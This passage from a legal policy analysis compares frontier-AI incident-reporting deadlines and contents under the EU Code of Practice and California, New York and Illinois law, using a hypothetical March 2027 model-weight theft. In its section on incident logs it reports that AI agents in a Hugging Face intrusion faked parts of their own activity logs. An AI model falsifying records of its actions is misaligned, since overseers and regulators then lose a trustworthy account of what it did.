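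Each period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and the developer can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm. If a power company loses control of its network after an attack, the developer may learn from server logs that the attackers used its model but not know for weeks whether the model's actions caused the failure. If it reasonably suspects that they did, it must still report within two days of learning that the model was involved.

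The Code allows later reporting in "exceptional circumstances", which its glossary does not define. The reporting sections of the three state laws have no equivalent exception.

#### Later reports

After the initial report, the Code requires the signatory to send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

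Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A signatory can thus resolve a theft of model weights without recovering every copy, which might be impossible. Because it largely decides when its measures are sufficient, it has some control over when the 60 days begin. If it postpones that decision, it has to keep sending updates every four weeks.

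The states set no deadlines for follow-up reports. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report. An early report to New York or Illinois could therefore be the only one the state receives, even if the developer's first explanation turns out to be wrong. The Code's approach is better because it calls for early notice and then requires the company to correct and complete it.

### Weekends, holidays and time zones

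EU law has general rules for counting time, in the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971). For a period expressed in days, they work as follows:

- The day of the event does not count. The first day of the period is the next one, and the period runs until the end of its last day.
- Weekends and holidays in the middle of the period count.
- If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period continues until the end of the next working day.
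- A period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

These rules can double the Code's shortest period, from two days to four. If a developer learns on a Friday that its model has disrupted critical infrastructure, the two days are Saturday and Sunday. The weekend rule would move the end to Monday, but the period must include at least two working days, so it runs until the end of Tuesday.

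A developer may not be able to rely on this extra time, because the Regulation applies to acts of the Council and the Commission, and the Code is voluntary. A signatory could argue that the Code exists to implement the AI Act and should follow the same rules, but the AI Office might count calendar days. The cautious approach is to start counting the day after the event, as the Regulation does, without extending a deadline that falls on a Saturday or Sunday.

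If the Regulation does apply, the relevant holidays are those of the place or EU institution where the company must act. For a report to the AI Office, this would presumably mean the Commission's holidays. A deadline that falls on Easter Monday would move to Tuesday, but one that falls on Thanksgiving would not move.

California's Government Code, New York's General Construction Law and the Illinois Statute on Statutes also have general rules for computing time. All three leave out the first day of a period and generally allow someone to act on the next business day if the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday. These rules suit California's 15-day period well, but it is less clear that they extend a 72-hour period, because they were written mainly for periods counted in days. New York's reporting section does not mention weekends, so a developer that waits until Monday takes a risk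 it can avoid by filing on Saturday.

A period counted in hours ends at the same moment in every time zone, so 72 hours that end at 09:00 in New York end at 08:00 in Chicago. Time zones can change a deadline counted in days, because an event at 20:00 on Monday in New York happens at 02:00 on Tuesday in Brussels. The EU Regulation does not address this. A developer can avoid the problem by counting from Monday, the earlier date, and filing before midnight in Brussels.

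### A theft of model weights in March 2027

This hypothetical event shows how the deadlines interact. On Monday 1 March 2027 at 09:00, a developer confirms that hackers have copied a frontier model's weights. On Wednesday 3 March at 09:00, it learns facts linking the stolen model to a hospital outage and a patient's injury. On Monday 8 March at 09:00, it formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

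The dates below depend on several assumptions:

- The developer is based in New York, offers the model in all three states and has signed the Code. Times are New York time unless another place is named.
- The developer had no good reason to suspect the theft before Monday.
- The hospital is in Belgium. The patient's injury is serious, and the outage caused it.
- Authorities accept that the theft "results in" the injury, even though the hackers' attack came in between.
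- The theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.
- Each of the Code's periods starts when the developer connects the model with that particular harm.

#### Monday and Wednesday

What the developer knows on Monday morning triggers only the EU deadline. It knows of no injury, so the theft is not yet a critical safety incident under state law. The Code's five-day period for reporting a cybersecurity breach begins on Tuesday and ends on Saturday 6 March. If the EU Regulation applies, the developer has until the end of Monday 8 March.

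On Wednesday, the developer learns facts that give it reason to believe that stolen weights have led to an injury, so its reports to New York and Illinois are due 72 hours later, on Saturday 6 March at 09:00. California's 15-day deadline is Thursday 18 March if learning these facts counts as discovery.

If the hackers are still attacking hospitals, the developer must also alert a suitable authority by 09:00 on Thursday. The Belgian police would be an obvious choice, because they can reach the hospital quickly. The developer might also contact American law enforcement to have the theft investigated and to avoid an argument over whether alerting a foreign police force satisfies the state laws.

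#### Whether the outage meets the infrastructure tier

Wednesday's facts may also start the Code's two-day reporting period, which would end on Friday 5 March at midnight in Brussels, or 18:00 in New York. The report on the outage would then be due before the report on the theft, even though the developer learned about the outage two days later.

Whether the two-day limit applies depends on whether the disruption was "serious and irreversible". If the hospital restores its systems from backups within a day, the outage was probably reversible, even if it was dangerous while it lasted. The limit is more likely to apply if the attack permanently destroyed patient records or equipment the hospital needs to operate. The injury may be permanent, but the Code treats harm to health separately and allows 15 days to report it.

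The developer may not know on Friday whether the hospital can recover, so the safest course is to send one initial report by then, covering the theft, the outage and the injury. The developer would lose at most one day compared with the Saturday deadline for the breach.

#### The formal determination

If the developer waited until the determination on Monday 8 March to start its reports, it would already be two days late under the better reading of New York's law and the plain terms of the Illinois law. On the more lenient reading of New York's law, its New York report would be due at 09:00 on Thursday 11 March.

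In California, the determination could move the deadline to Tuesday 23 March if "discovery" means reaching a formal conclusion. The earlier date of 18 March is safer. The developer has little reason to wait for either date, since it will already have had to describe the incident to two other states.

| Due, New York time | Report | Counted from | What could change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Alert to police or another suitable authority | Wednesday 3 March | Due only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
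| Friday 5 March, 18:00 | AI Office: infrastructure | Wednesday 3 March | Due only if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | New York: DIGIT | Wednesday 3 March | Monday 8 March if the state's weekend rule covers periods in hours; Thursday 11 March on the lenient reading |
| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | Illinois: the Agency and the Attorney General | Wednesday 3 March | Monday 8 March if the state's weekend rule covers periods in hours |
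| Saturday 6 March, 18:00 | AI Office: cybersecurity breach | Monday 1 March | Monday 8 March, 18:00, if the EU Regulation applies |
| Thursday 18 March | California: Cal OES | Wednesday 3 March | Tuesday 23 March if discovery means the formal determination |
| Thursday 18 March, 19:00 | AI Office: serious harm to health | Wednesday 3 March | None under these assumptions |

The last row shows 19:00 because American clocks go forward on 14 March, two weeks before European ones, temporarily reducing the time difference to five hours.

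If the developer sends its initial EU report on Friday 5 March, its first intermediate report is due by Friday 2 April. If it resolves the incident on 15 April, it won't need another intermediate report, and the final report will be due by 14 June.

### If a patient dies later

Now suppose the injured patient dies on Friday 12 March, and the developer learns of this at 09:00 the same day. None of the state deadlines change, because the injury was enough to start them. The developer will already have reported to New York and Illinois. It may amend those reports to include the death, but it doesn't have to.

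The death does add a deadline under the Code. Ten days from the death on 12 March is Monday 22 March. However, the Code counts from awareness of the model's involvement "in the incident", which the developer has known about since 3 March. A literal reading would therefore make the deadline Saturday 13 March, the day after the death. That reading can't be right in every case, because if the patient had died two weeks after the attack, the report would have been overdue before the death. The developer should still send an update promptly rather than rely on having until 22 March.

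The dates change much more if the outage injured nobody before the patient died, because the state deadlines would then run from 12 March instead of 3 March.

| Report | Original example | Injured patient dies on 12 March | No injury before the death on 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | No change | Monday 15 March, 10:00 |
| California, counted from learning the facts | Thursday 18 March | No change | Saturday 27 March, or Monday 29 March under the state's weekend rule |
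| AI Office: cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 March | No change | No change |
| AI Office: serious harm to health | Thursday 18 March | No change | Not due |
| AI Office: death | Not due | Monday 22 March | Monday 22 March |

The new deadline in New York is 10:00 because the 72 hours include the night the clocks go forward. A developer that still files by 09:00 avoids any dispute about the missing hour.

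In this version, the developer knows about the theft on 1 March and the hospital outage on 3 March, but has no duty to report to any of the three states until 12 March. Even the 24-hour rule would not apply while the hospital struggled to treat patients, because nobody had yet been hurt. The AI Office should have received a report by 6 March, or by 8 March at the latest.

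## Preparing reports with different contents

A developer can meet California's or New York's reporting requirement with a few sentences. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office far more about the same event and keep sending updates until it has resolved the incident. Writing all the reports together makes sense because a regulator who compares them later will notice any inconsistencies.

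### What each report must contain

California and New York ask for the same four items: the date of the critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The Code lists nine items, seven of which belong in the initial report. The other two, the root cause and any related patterns, can follow later.

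| Information | California and New York | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or the best approximation |
| Why the event is reportable | Yes | Not a separate item |
| What happened | Short and plain statement | Chain of events that led to the incident |
| Internal use | Yes or no | Not a separate item |
| Model involved | Not a separate item | Initial report |
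| Harm, and who suffered it | Not a separate item | Initial report |
| Available material on the model's involvement | No | Initial report |
| What the developer has done or plans to do | No | Initial report |
| What the developer recommends that authorities do | No | Initial report |
| Root cause | No | Can follow later |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | No | Can follow later |

Under the Code, signatories provide this information to the best of their knowledge and must note in the report any information they don't yet have. Reports on more severe incidents need more detail.

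The root-cause analysis is the most demanding item. It must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If thieves run a stolen model on their own computers, the developer has no record of their inputs or the model's outputs. In its final report, the developer may have to explain how the thieves got in and state that it can only guess at the rest.

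The state reports are shorter but can still be hard to fill in. If hackers steal a model and use it to injure someone, the "date" could be the day they copied the weights or the day of the injury. The definition depends on both events, so the developer should give both dates. Neither law defines internal use, but a test that a company runs on its own model most naturally counts. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to say that the Hugging Face intrusion involved internal use, if it had owed a report.

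None of the lists includes the date the developer learned of the incident, so DIGIT could receive a complete report and be unable to tell whether it arrived on time. A developer that reported promptly should volunteer this date to show that it met the deadline.

For the theft and hospital attack in the March 2027 example, the statement to either state could be as short as this:

> On or about 26 February 2027, unknown people copied the weights of a frontier model from a company server. The company confirmed this on 1 March. On 3 March it learned that attackers had used the copied model against a hospital in Belgium, and that a patient suffered a serious injury during the outage that followed. The company has not yet confirmed how the outage led to the injury.

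The developer would add that the event qualifies because the weights were stolen and an injury resulted. It would give the AI Office the same facts, plus the seven initial items that the Code requires.

### Corrections and additional information

The Code requires later corrections but the states make them optional, so officials could be working from contradictory accounts. Suppose the developer finds in April that the hospital's outage began before the attack, so the stolen model probably didn't cause the injury. It must tell the AI Office in its next update, but neither state's reporting section requires it to tell Cal OES or DIGIT.

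The developer should send the correction to everyone who received the original claim. Uncorrected state reports could mislead officials who are still using them to plan, and amending them would take minutes once the EU update is written.

New York may later require more information. Section 1429, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". The section authorises DIGIT to make rules but does not itself create a follow-up duty. DIGIT could use it to require a root-cause analysis and a final report by a set date, which would bring New York's requirements much closer to the Code's. SB 53 gives Cal OES no matching power.

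#### Forms and official guidance

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the state's reporting portal but shows no form fields and does not explain how the office interprets terms such as "discovering" or "deceptive techniques".

New York's portal requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an unsigned blog post. According to National Law Review, DFS has confirmed in guidance that developers may amend their reports, and has set a deadline for the separate summaries of internal-use risk of 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. A company that made a worrying discovery in early January could wait until the end of April to mention it in a summary, unless it had agreed another schedule with the office.

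Developers should open the portals and look at the forms before an incident. They can draft the statutory items in advance, but a portal may have a character limit or need an account that only one employee can use.

### Who can read a report

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist can't use those laws to obtain one. Officials can still share the reports, but how freely they can do so depends on the state.

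In California, the Attorney General or Cal OES may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The list omits other states and foreign authorities, so it gives Cal OES no express power to send a report to DIGIT or the AI Office. Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

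New York's rule is looser. The New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and DIGIT "may consider" the same risks. Those entities could include Cal OES and perhaps even the AI Office. DIGIT must also consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who can sue a large developer for reporting late. A developer should write its New York report assuming that the Attorney General will read it.

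New York's public-records exemption also covers copies that DIGIT sends to other government bodies. This probably protects a copy held elsewhere in New York's government, but a state can't exempt a document from another government's disclosure law. If DIGIT forwards a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply to that copy, and the developer would have to rely on that law's exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

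An exemption from public-records law does not make a report privileged in court. Someone injured in the incident could sue the developer and ask the judge to order the developer to produce the report.

Article 78 of the AI Act protects reports by requiring the Commission and national authorities to safeguard trade secrets and other confidential information. They may share it with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The public can request Commission documents under the EU's general access rules. Those rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, but an overriding public interest can defeat them, so the protection is less absolute than in California and New York. The Commission can also reveal that a report exists, as it did in September when it confirmed that OpenAI had reported on the German website.

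#### The yearly summaries

Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and may also recommend changes to the law. WRFA describes the New York report as public, although the statute only requires the office to send it to the governor and certain legislators.

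Companies will be hard to keep anonymous because so few train frontier models, and New York must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. If a summary mentioned one theft of model weights followed by an attack on a hospital, most readers could work out which company was involved. The offices could avoid this by publishing little more than the number of incidents, but legislators would then learn almost nothing about why incidents happen.

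### How one report affects another deadline

A report to one authority is evidence of what the developer knew when it filed the report, and it can show that the developer's report to another authority was late.

In the March 2027 example, the developer sends its initial report to the AI Office on Friday 5 March at 18:00, New York time. The report mentions the injured patient because the Code requires it to describe the harm and who suffered it. If the developer then waits for its formal determination on 8 March and reports to New York on 11 March, the EU report shows that it knew of the injury by 5 March. New York's 72 hours, counted from the EU report, would have ended on Monday 8 March at 18:00. The developer could still argue that only its determination started New York's clock, but it could no longer say that it had lacked the facts.

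New York officials might not get the report from the EU because of its confidentiality rules, but the state's Attorney General could demand the developer's copy in an investigation.

A New York report can also affect the California deadline. If the developer reports to DIGIT on Saturday 6 March, it can hardly tell Cal OES that it discovered the incident on 8 March. Even if discovery requires a formal conclusion, the developer had reached one by the time it filed in New York. California's 15 days would then end no later than Sunday 21 March, not counting any weekend extension, instead of Tuesday 23 March.

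However, a report is evidence only of the facts in it. If the developer had told the AI Office about the theft on Monday 1 March, before it knew of any injury, the report would not have started a state clock. Each fact should therefore be dated separately. A vague sentence such as "the company has been monitoring reports of harm" could suggest that the developer knew of the injury days before it did.

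Another reporting clock starts when the developer learns the relevant facts, even if its lawyers leave them out of the first report to avoid starting it. Staff emails will often show when the developer learned them. Leaving out a known injury would also make the EU report incomplete.

### One procedure for all the reports

The developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping one log, giving one person the power to file, and writing the facts once.

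#### The log

National Law Review advises New York developers to record when relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when the company made its reporting decisions. For an incident that crosses borders, the log should also use a single time zone and note which clocks each new fact might start. A log for the March example could begin like this:

| Time (UTC) | What the company learned or decided | Who | Effect on reporting |
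|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:00 | The company confirms that hackers copied a frontier model's weights on or about 26 February. No known injury. | Security engineer | EU clock for a cybersecurity breach |
| 3 March, 14:00 | Evidence links the stolen model to a hospital outage and a serious injury. | Support manager | State clocks; EU clocks for health and perhaps infrastructure |
| 3 March, 15:30 | The attackers may still be active. The company calls the Belgian police. | Incident lead | Meets the 24-hour rule if the police are a suitable authority |
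| 3 March, 17:00 | The company will report to the AI Office and all three states by 5 March. | Incident lead | Sets one filing date, ahead of every deadline |

The log should record when an employee first learned each fact, even if the incident lead heard later. It should also include decisions not to report, with reasons. If a company decides that a model's behaviour did not amount to deception and a regulator later disagrees, a dated explanation would at least show that the company considered the question.

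Staff should check the log against records that the model couldn't have changed. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked parts of their own activity logs, so a timeline based only on those logs could have been wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. Developers can preserve data and improve tracing before the law requires it.

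Lawyers should keep their advice in a separate file from the log. The developer may want to show the log to a regulator, which would be much harder if it contained legal advice.

#### The decision-maker

One person should decide whether and when to file, with a deputy for nights and weekends. They should consult engineers and lawyers but shouldn't need a committee's approval, because a 72-hour period that starts on a Friday evening can end before the committee next meets.

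In an account published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI described formal incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff from several departments. The institute found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Even OpenAI's account does not show that anyone on call is authorized to file a report, which matters most when a deadline falls on a Saturday.

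#### The common core and the annexes

The common core is a page or two of facts that goes to every authority in the same words. It gives the model's name, the dates, the known harm and the company's response so far, and it marks each fact as confirmed, suspected or unknown. The developer then adds an annex for each authority:

- The California and New York annexes explain which kind of critical safety incident occurred and whether internal use was involved.
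- The Illinois annex follows that state's own instructions, and the developer sends the report to both of the state's authorities.
- The EU annex covers the model's involvement and what the company recommends that officials do, and lists the information still to come. The developer also works out which national authorities need a copy.

The developer files everything by the earliest deadline that might apply. If a fact changes, the developer corrects the core first, then sends the correction to every recipient.

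The core should not contain legal conclusions, since the same event can be a serious incident in the EU but not a critical safety incident in California. If the core calls the event a "critical safety incident" because New York's form requires the phrase, the company will have conceded that point in every jurisdiction where it files.

### Whether to file everywhere at once

Filing with every authority on the same day lets the company write one account while memories are fresh, without tracking five separate dates. No regulator learns about the incident from another one, and the company avoids the risk of relying on a generous reading of California's "discovering" or New York's "determination".

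The main objection to reporting early to California is that early accounts are often wrong. California allows 15 days, and a developer that uses them could send Cal OES a more accurate report than it sent New York. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can face penalties for them, as McGuireWoods (2025) and Morrison Foerster note. California, though, exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A report that labels a suspicion as a suspicion should be fairly safe, and the developer has to send its early account to New York anyway. If it waits to tell California, Cal OES will have no account for several days.

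Admissions are a more serious concern. The state reports require a developer to explain why the event qualifies, which may mean writing that its model deceived it or that its stolen weights led to an injury. A plaintiff could quote that explanation in court. The developer can reduce this risk by stating the facts that meet the definition and adding that its investigation continues, but it can't leave the reasons out. GovAI proposes pilot safe harbours, which would give some form of protection to companies that report early and candidly. They would make the most difference for deception, where the company often decides whether anyone outside hears about the event.

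#### Events that may not be reportable

Filing everywhere is much harder to justify when the event clearly falls outside a state's definition. When the developer confirms the theft on 1 March, it knows of no injury. If it filed a precautionary report with New York that day, it would have to explain why the theft qualified, and it would have no reasons to give.

A precautionary report might also have less protection from public disclosure. New York's public-records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident" that a developer submits under the reporting section, and California's wording is almost the same. If the event was not a critical safety incident, someone could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would punish companies for being careful. Other exemptions could still protect trade secrets. But a developer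 can't be sure that a voluntary report will be as confidential as a required one.

Too many reports could also overwhelm the state offices, which must review every one that developers submit. DIGIT was still hiring in September, though WRFA reported that staff from elsewhere in DFS were already helping. In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the design choices California faces in implementing its law. The AI Office may face the same problem if more companies file reports that the law does not require, as Hennis thinks OpenAI may have done.

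On balance, a developer should file on the same day with every authority whose rule the event plausibly triggers, and keep a draft ready for the others. In the March example, the developer would report the theft to the AI Office and prepare drafts for the three states, which it would complete when it learns of the injury. If state officials need to know about the theft sooner, the developer can call them without claiming that a critical safety incident has occurred.

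### How an auditor would recognise failure

An auditor should read the company's raw records before its reports, because the records show when staff first discussed the facts, while the reports contain the dates the company chose to give. If a support manager wrote "a patient was hurt" in a chat message on Wednesday but the company logged Friday as the day it learned of the injury, the procedure has failed, even if every report was on time counting from Friday.

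Other signs of failure are easy to look for:

- Several incidents show a "determination" just under 72 hours before the New York report, which suggests that the company set the determination date to suit the deadline.
- One authority received a fact that the company already knew but left out of another report that required it.
- The company corrected its EU report and left the state reports unchanged.
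- Staff closed an event as "not reportable" without recording which part of the definition it failed to meet.
- Four weeks passed after the initial EU report with no update, although the incident was still unresolved.

The auditor can also test the procedure with a simulated incident. National Law Review recommends this to see whether staff recognise a possible trigger and reach the right decision-maker. The test would be most useful on a Friday evening when the usual decision-maker is away. If nobody with authority to file answers before Monday, the company could miss a 72-hour deadline even with a well-written plan.

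A large developer's safety framework must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a deadline it promises there is enforceable. If a company promises to escalate every suspected theft within an hour, missing that deadline may have consequences beyond a late incident report. The company should publish only deadlines its staff can meet, but the framework should still be specific enough for an auditor to test.

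### Proposals for a single filing

#### The EU's single entry point

The EU already has a system that lets companies report some cybersecurity incidents once. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices, to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. The system passes each notification to ENISA and to national response teams in the countries where the product is available.

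An AI developer might have to report both on this platform and to the AI Office. If hackers stole a model and also compromised the security of an app that the company sells in the EU, two laws could apply to the same incident, with different forms and deadlines.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed building a single entry point for incident reports on top of the platform, to be run by ENISA. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. Companies would use the entry point to report incidents under several laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the DORA rules for financial firms. The proposal did not include serious-incident reports under the AI Act. The package's amendments to the AI Act are in a separate bill, so passing that bill does not create the entry point.

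The European Parliament and the Council must approve the entry point, and the proposal allowed about 18 months after that to get it running. Even if both had approved it the day the Commission proposed it, it would not have opened until about May 2027. Developers preparing for January should plan to report to the AI Office separately.

The Commission should add the AI Act to the list. If hackers stole a model along with customers' personal data, the developer would have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours and the AI Office within five days, largely about the same facts. A shared portal would let the developer enter those facts once, but the developer would still have to apply two definitions and meet two deadlines.

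#### The US experience with cyber reporting

The United States has already tried to reduce duplicate reporting of cyberattacks. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents were in force or proposed. It recommended that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form, and study a single reporting portal.

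The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was meant to bring much of this reporting together. It gave the job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and then missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. Many commenters had asked CISA to align it more closely with other federal reporting rules.

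Once the rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report a qualifying cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. Depending on its final scope, the rule may cover some AI developers, so the effort to reduce overlapping duties could add to the reports they must file.

CISA has made faster progress with its voluntary reporting form. In November 2026 it removed duplicate questions and adopted standard terms for attackers' methods, so that analysts can spot attacks that may be linked (Help Net Security, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, 2026). CISA estimates that preparing and completing a report takes 30 minutes.

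AI regulators could copy this approach without waiting for their legislatures to agree on deadlines. Cal OES and DIGIT already collect the same four items, and they could add optional fields that match the Code's list. A developer could then paste the same facts into each form, and officials allowed to share reports could compare them more easily. This would be simplest now, while the offices have few reports and New York has none.

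## Using a federal standard to satisfy state reporting duties

California and New York both let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's rule, but only after the state has named that standard in a regulation ("designation"). Once a developer opts in, the state treats it as meeting the state duty for as long as it meets the federal standard ("deemed compliance").

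Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. In May 2026, Cal OES's reporting page directed developers to the state portal and listed no federal alternative. New York's power to designate takes effect on 1 January 2027, along with the rest of its reporting section. For now, developers should plan to report to each state directly. If Congress or a federal agency later writes a standard, the wording of the two state laws will determine how much of the state duty it could replace.

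### California's procedure

The procedure is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, reproduced by Counsel Stack:

1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's incident-reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in California's section, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
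2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares its intent to Cal OES.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

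Cal OES decides whether to designate a federal standard, so a developer can't insist on using one just because it is strict enough. The section sets no deadline for the declaration, but it describes a developer that "intends to comply" through the federal standard. A developer should therefore declare before an incident rather than after missing a state deadline.

The federal document does not have to require any report to California. If a developer opts in and reports an incident to a federal agency, Cal OES may never learn of it. Cal OES's yearly summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so the legislature might not learn of the incident either.

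Revocation could be slow and then leave developers little time to report. Suppose a federal agency extends its deadline from 10 days to 30. Cal OES must then revoke the designation, but changing a California regulation normally involves public notice and a comment period. Developers could lawfully use the 30-day deadline in the meantime. The section provides no transition period once the revocation takes effect. In the March 2027 example, a developer that learned of the injury on 3 March and lost the federal option on 16 March would have two days left to report to Cal OES.

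### How New York's version differs

New York copied most of this procedure, but the text published by the New York State Senate is narrower in scope and requires copies.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the state compares the federal standard with | All of section 22757.13 | Subdivision 3 of section 1422, which contains the deadlines, the 24-hour alert and the option to amend a report |
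| What opting in satisfies | Section 22757.13 | Subdivision 3 only |
| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Due to DIGIT at the same time as the federal authorities receive the originals |
| Effect of failing the federal standard | Violation of the state's frontier AI law | Violation of the RAISE Act |

New York lists the facts that a report must contain in subdivision 1, which is not part of the comparison with a federal standard. If a federal standard required a full root-cause analysis, that requirement would therefore not clearly count toward meeting New York's test. Cal OES could give it some weight, because California's list of required facts is in the section that the office must compare with the federal standard.

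Under the copying rule, DIGIT learns about an incident when the federal government does. The rule covers "any critical safety incident reports" that the federal standard requires, so if that standard required monthly updates, DIGIT would get those too. New York's ordinary rule makes updates optional, so DIGIT might learn more from a developer that had opted out of the state rule than from one that followed it.

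Copies may also be better protected from public disclosure. A copy that a developer sends to DIGIT under section 1422 should fall under New York's public-records exemption. California's exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so it would not protect a report held only by a federal agency. Federal disclosure law would apply instead.

New York has the better rule because the state can see what happened and the developer still has to write only one report. Because designation is optional, Cal OES could probably get a similar result by refusing to designate a federal standard until the federal agency agreed to share reports with it.

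### What a designation leaves in place

The California and New York laws accept only federal documents, so a report to the EU AI Office cannot replace a state report. The developer in the March example must still file with Cal OES, even though it reports to the AI Office on 5 March, 13 days before California's deadline, and gives more detail than California requires.

The EU Code would have trouble passing the equivalence test even if the states accepted foreign standards. It gives developers longer to report a death than New York does, generally leaves out deception that causes no harm, and has no separate 24-hour alert for emergencies.

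A designation also covers only incident reporting. Large developers must still publish a safety framework, include their risk assessments in transparency reports and send the state summaries of risk from internal use. As Cal OES notes, California's duty to send those summaries is in section 22757.12, which deemed compliance does not cover. New York's is in subdivision 2. If DIGIT used its rulemaking power to require information after an incident, that duty would probably fall outside subdivision 3 as well.

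Opting in could create some extra work. If switching to the federal standard materially changed the incident procedures in a large developer's framework, both California's law and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would require the developer to publish the new framework and explain the change within 30 days.

#### Duties under other laws

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) makes the RAISE Act's duties "cumulative" with those under other law, which is consistent with deemed compliance. Deemed compliance is a way to satisfy the RAISE Act itself, while the cumulative clause concerns the developer's duties under other laws.

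A developer that opts into a federal standard in New York must therefore still report to California and the EU. To use the standard in California, it must make a separate declaration there, which it can do only if Cal OES has also designated the standard. Neither state's designation changes the developer's duty to report to the two Illinois authorities. Only Illinois law, or a federal law that overrides it, could provide a substitute for those reports.

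The same New York clause preserves "rights or remedies under existing law". If a stolen model injures someone, the victim can still sue the developer for failing to secure it, even if the developer met the federal reporting standard.

### When voluntary guidance becomes binding

Federal guidance usually carries no penalty for companies that don't follow it. But once a state has designated the guidance and a developer has opted in, the developer violates state law if it fails to meet the guidance, even if the federal agency that wrote it has no power to enforce it.

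Suppose federal guidance asks developers to report within 48 hours. A developer that has opted into the federal standard under New York's RAISE Act reports to the federal agency, with a copy to DIGIT, after 60 hours. It has violated the Act, although it would have been on time under the state's ordinary 72-hour rule. The Act makes failing the federal standard a violation in itself, so sending DIGIT a copy within 72 hours would not clearly excuse the developer.

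The developer can withdraw its declaration, but neither law says that withdrawing excuses a deadline the developer has already missed. Such an excuse would be strange, because it would let developers ignore the federal standard and withdraw when they were caught.

Some guidance would be too vague to enforce. For example, it would be hard for a company to violate a recommendation to "consider informing the authorities where appropriate". A state should not designate such guidance, because it contains no reporting standard that matches the state's.

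A long guidance document could cause the opposite problem. If it covered security testing as well as incident reports, a developer that opted in might not know whether it had to follow the whole document. The state laws refer to the designated document's standards and requirements without limiting them to reporting, so under a literal reading, a developer that skipped a recommended security test would violate state law.

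A developer that skipped a federal test would probably not face a fine specifically for that, however. New York's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from large developers for a list of failures, such as not reporting an incident, not sending a required document or not following their own framework. Skipping a federal test is not on the list, unless the developer committed to the test in its own framework. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes a similar list for California. The states could avoid the question by stating in the regulation that only the guidance's reporting provisions apply.

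Opting in makes most sense when federal law already binds the developer, because the developer has to meet the federal deadline anyway and opting in could spare it a separate state report. Opting into voluntary guidance is harder to justify. In California, the developer might give up a 15-day deadline for a shorter one and gain only the convenience of reporting elsewhere.

### What counts as equivalent

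Neither law defines "substantially equivalent". A state could compare the two sets of rules as a whole, letting a strict requirement make up for a weak one, or require a rough match on each important point. Either way, it would have to consider more than the length of the deadline, because a short deadline achieves little if it covers few events or starts late.

#### A federal seven-day deadline

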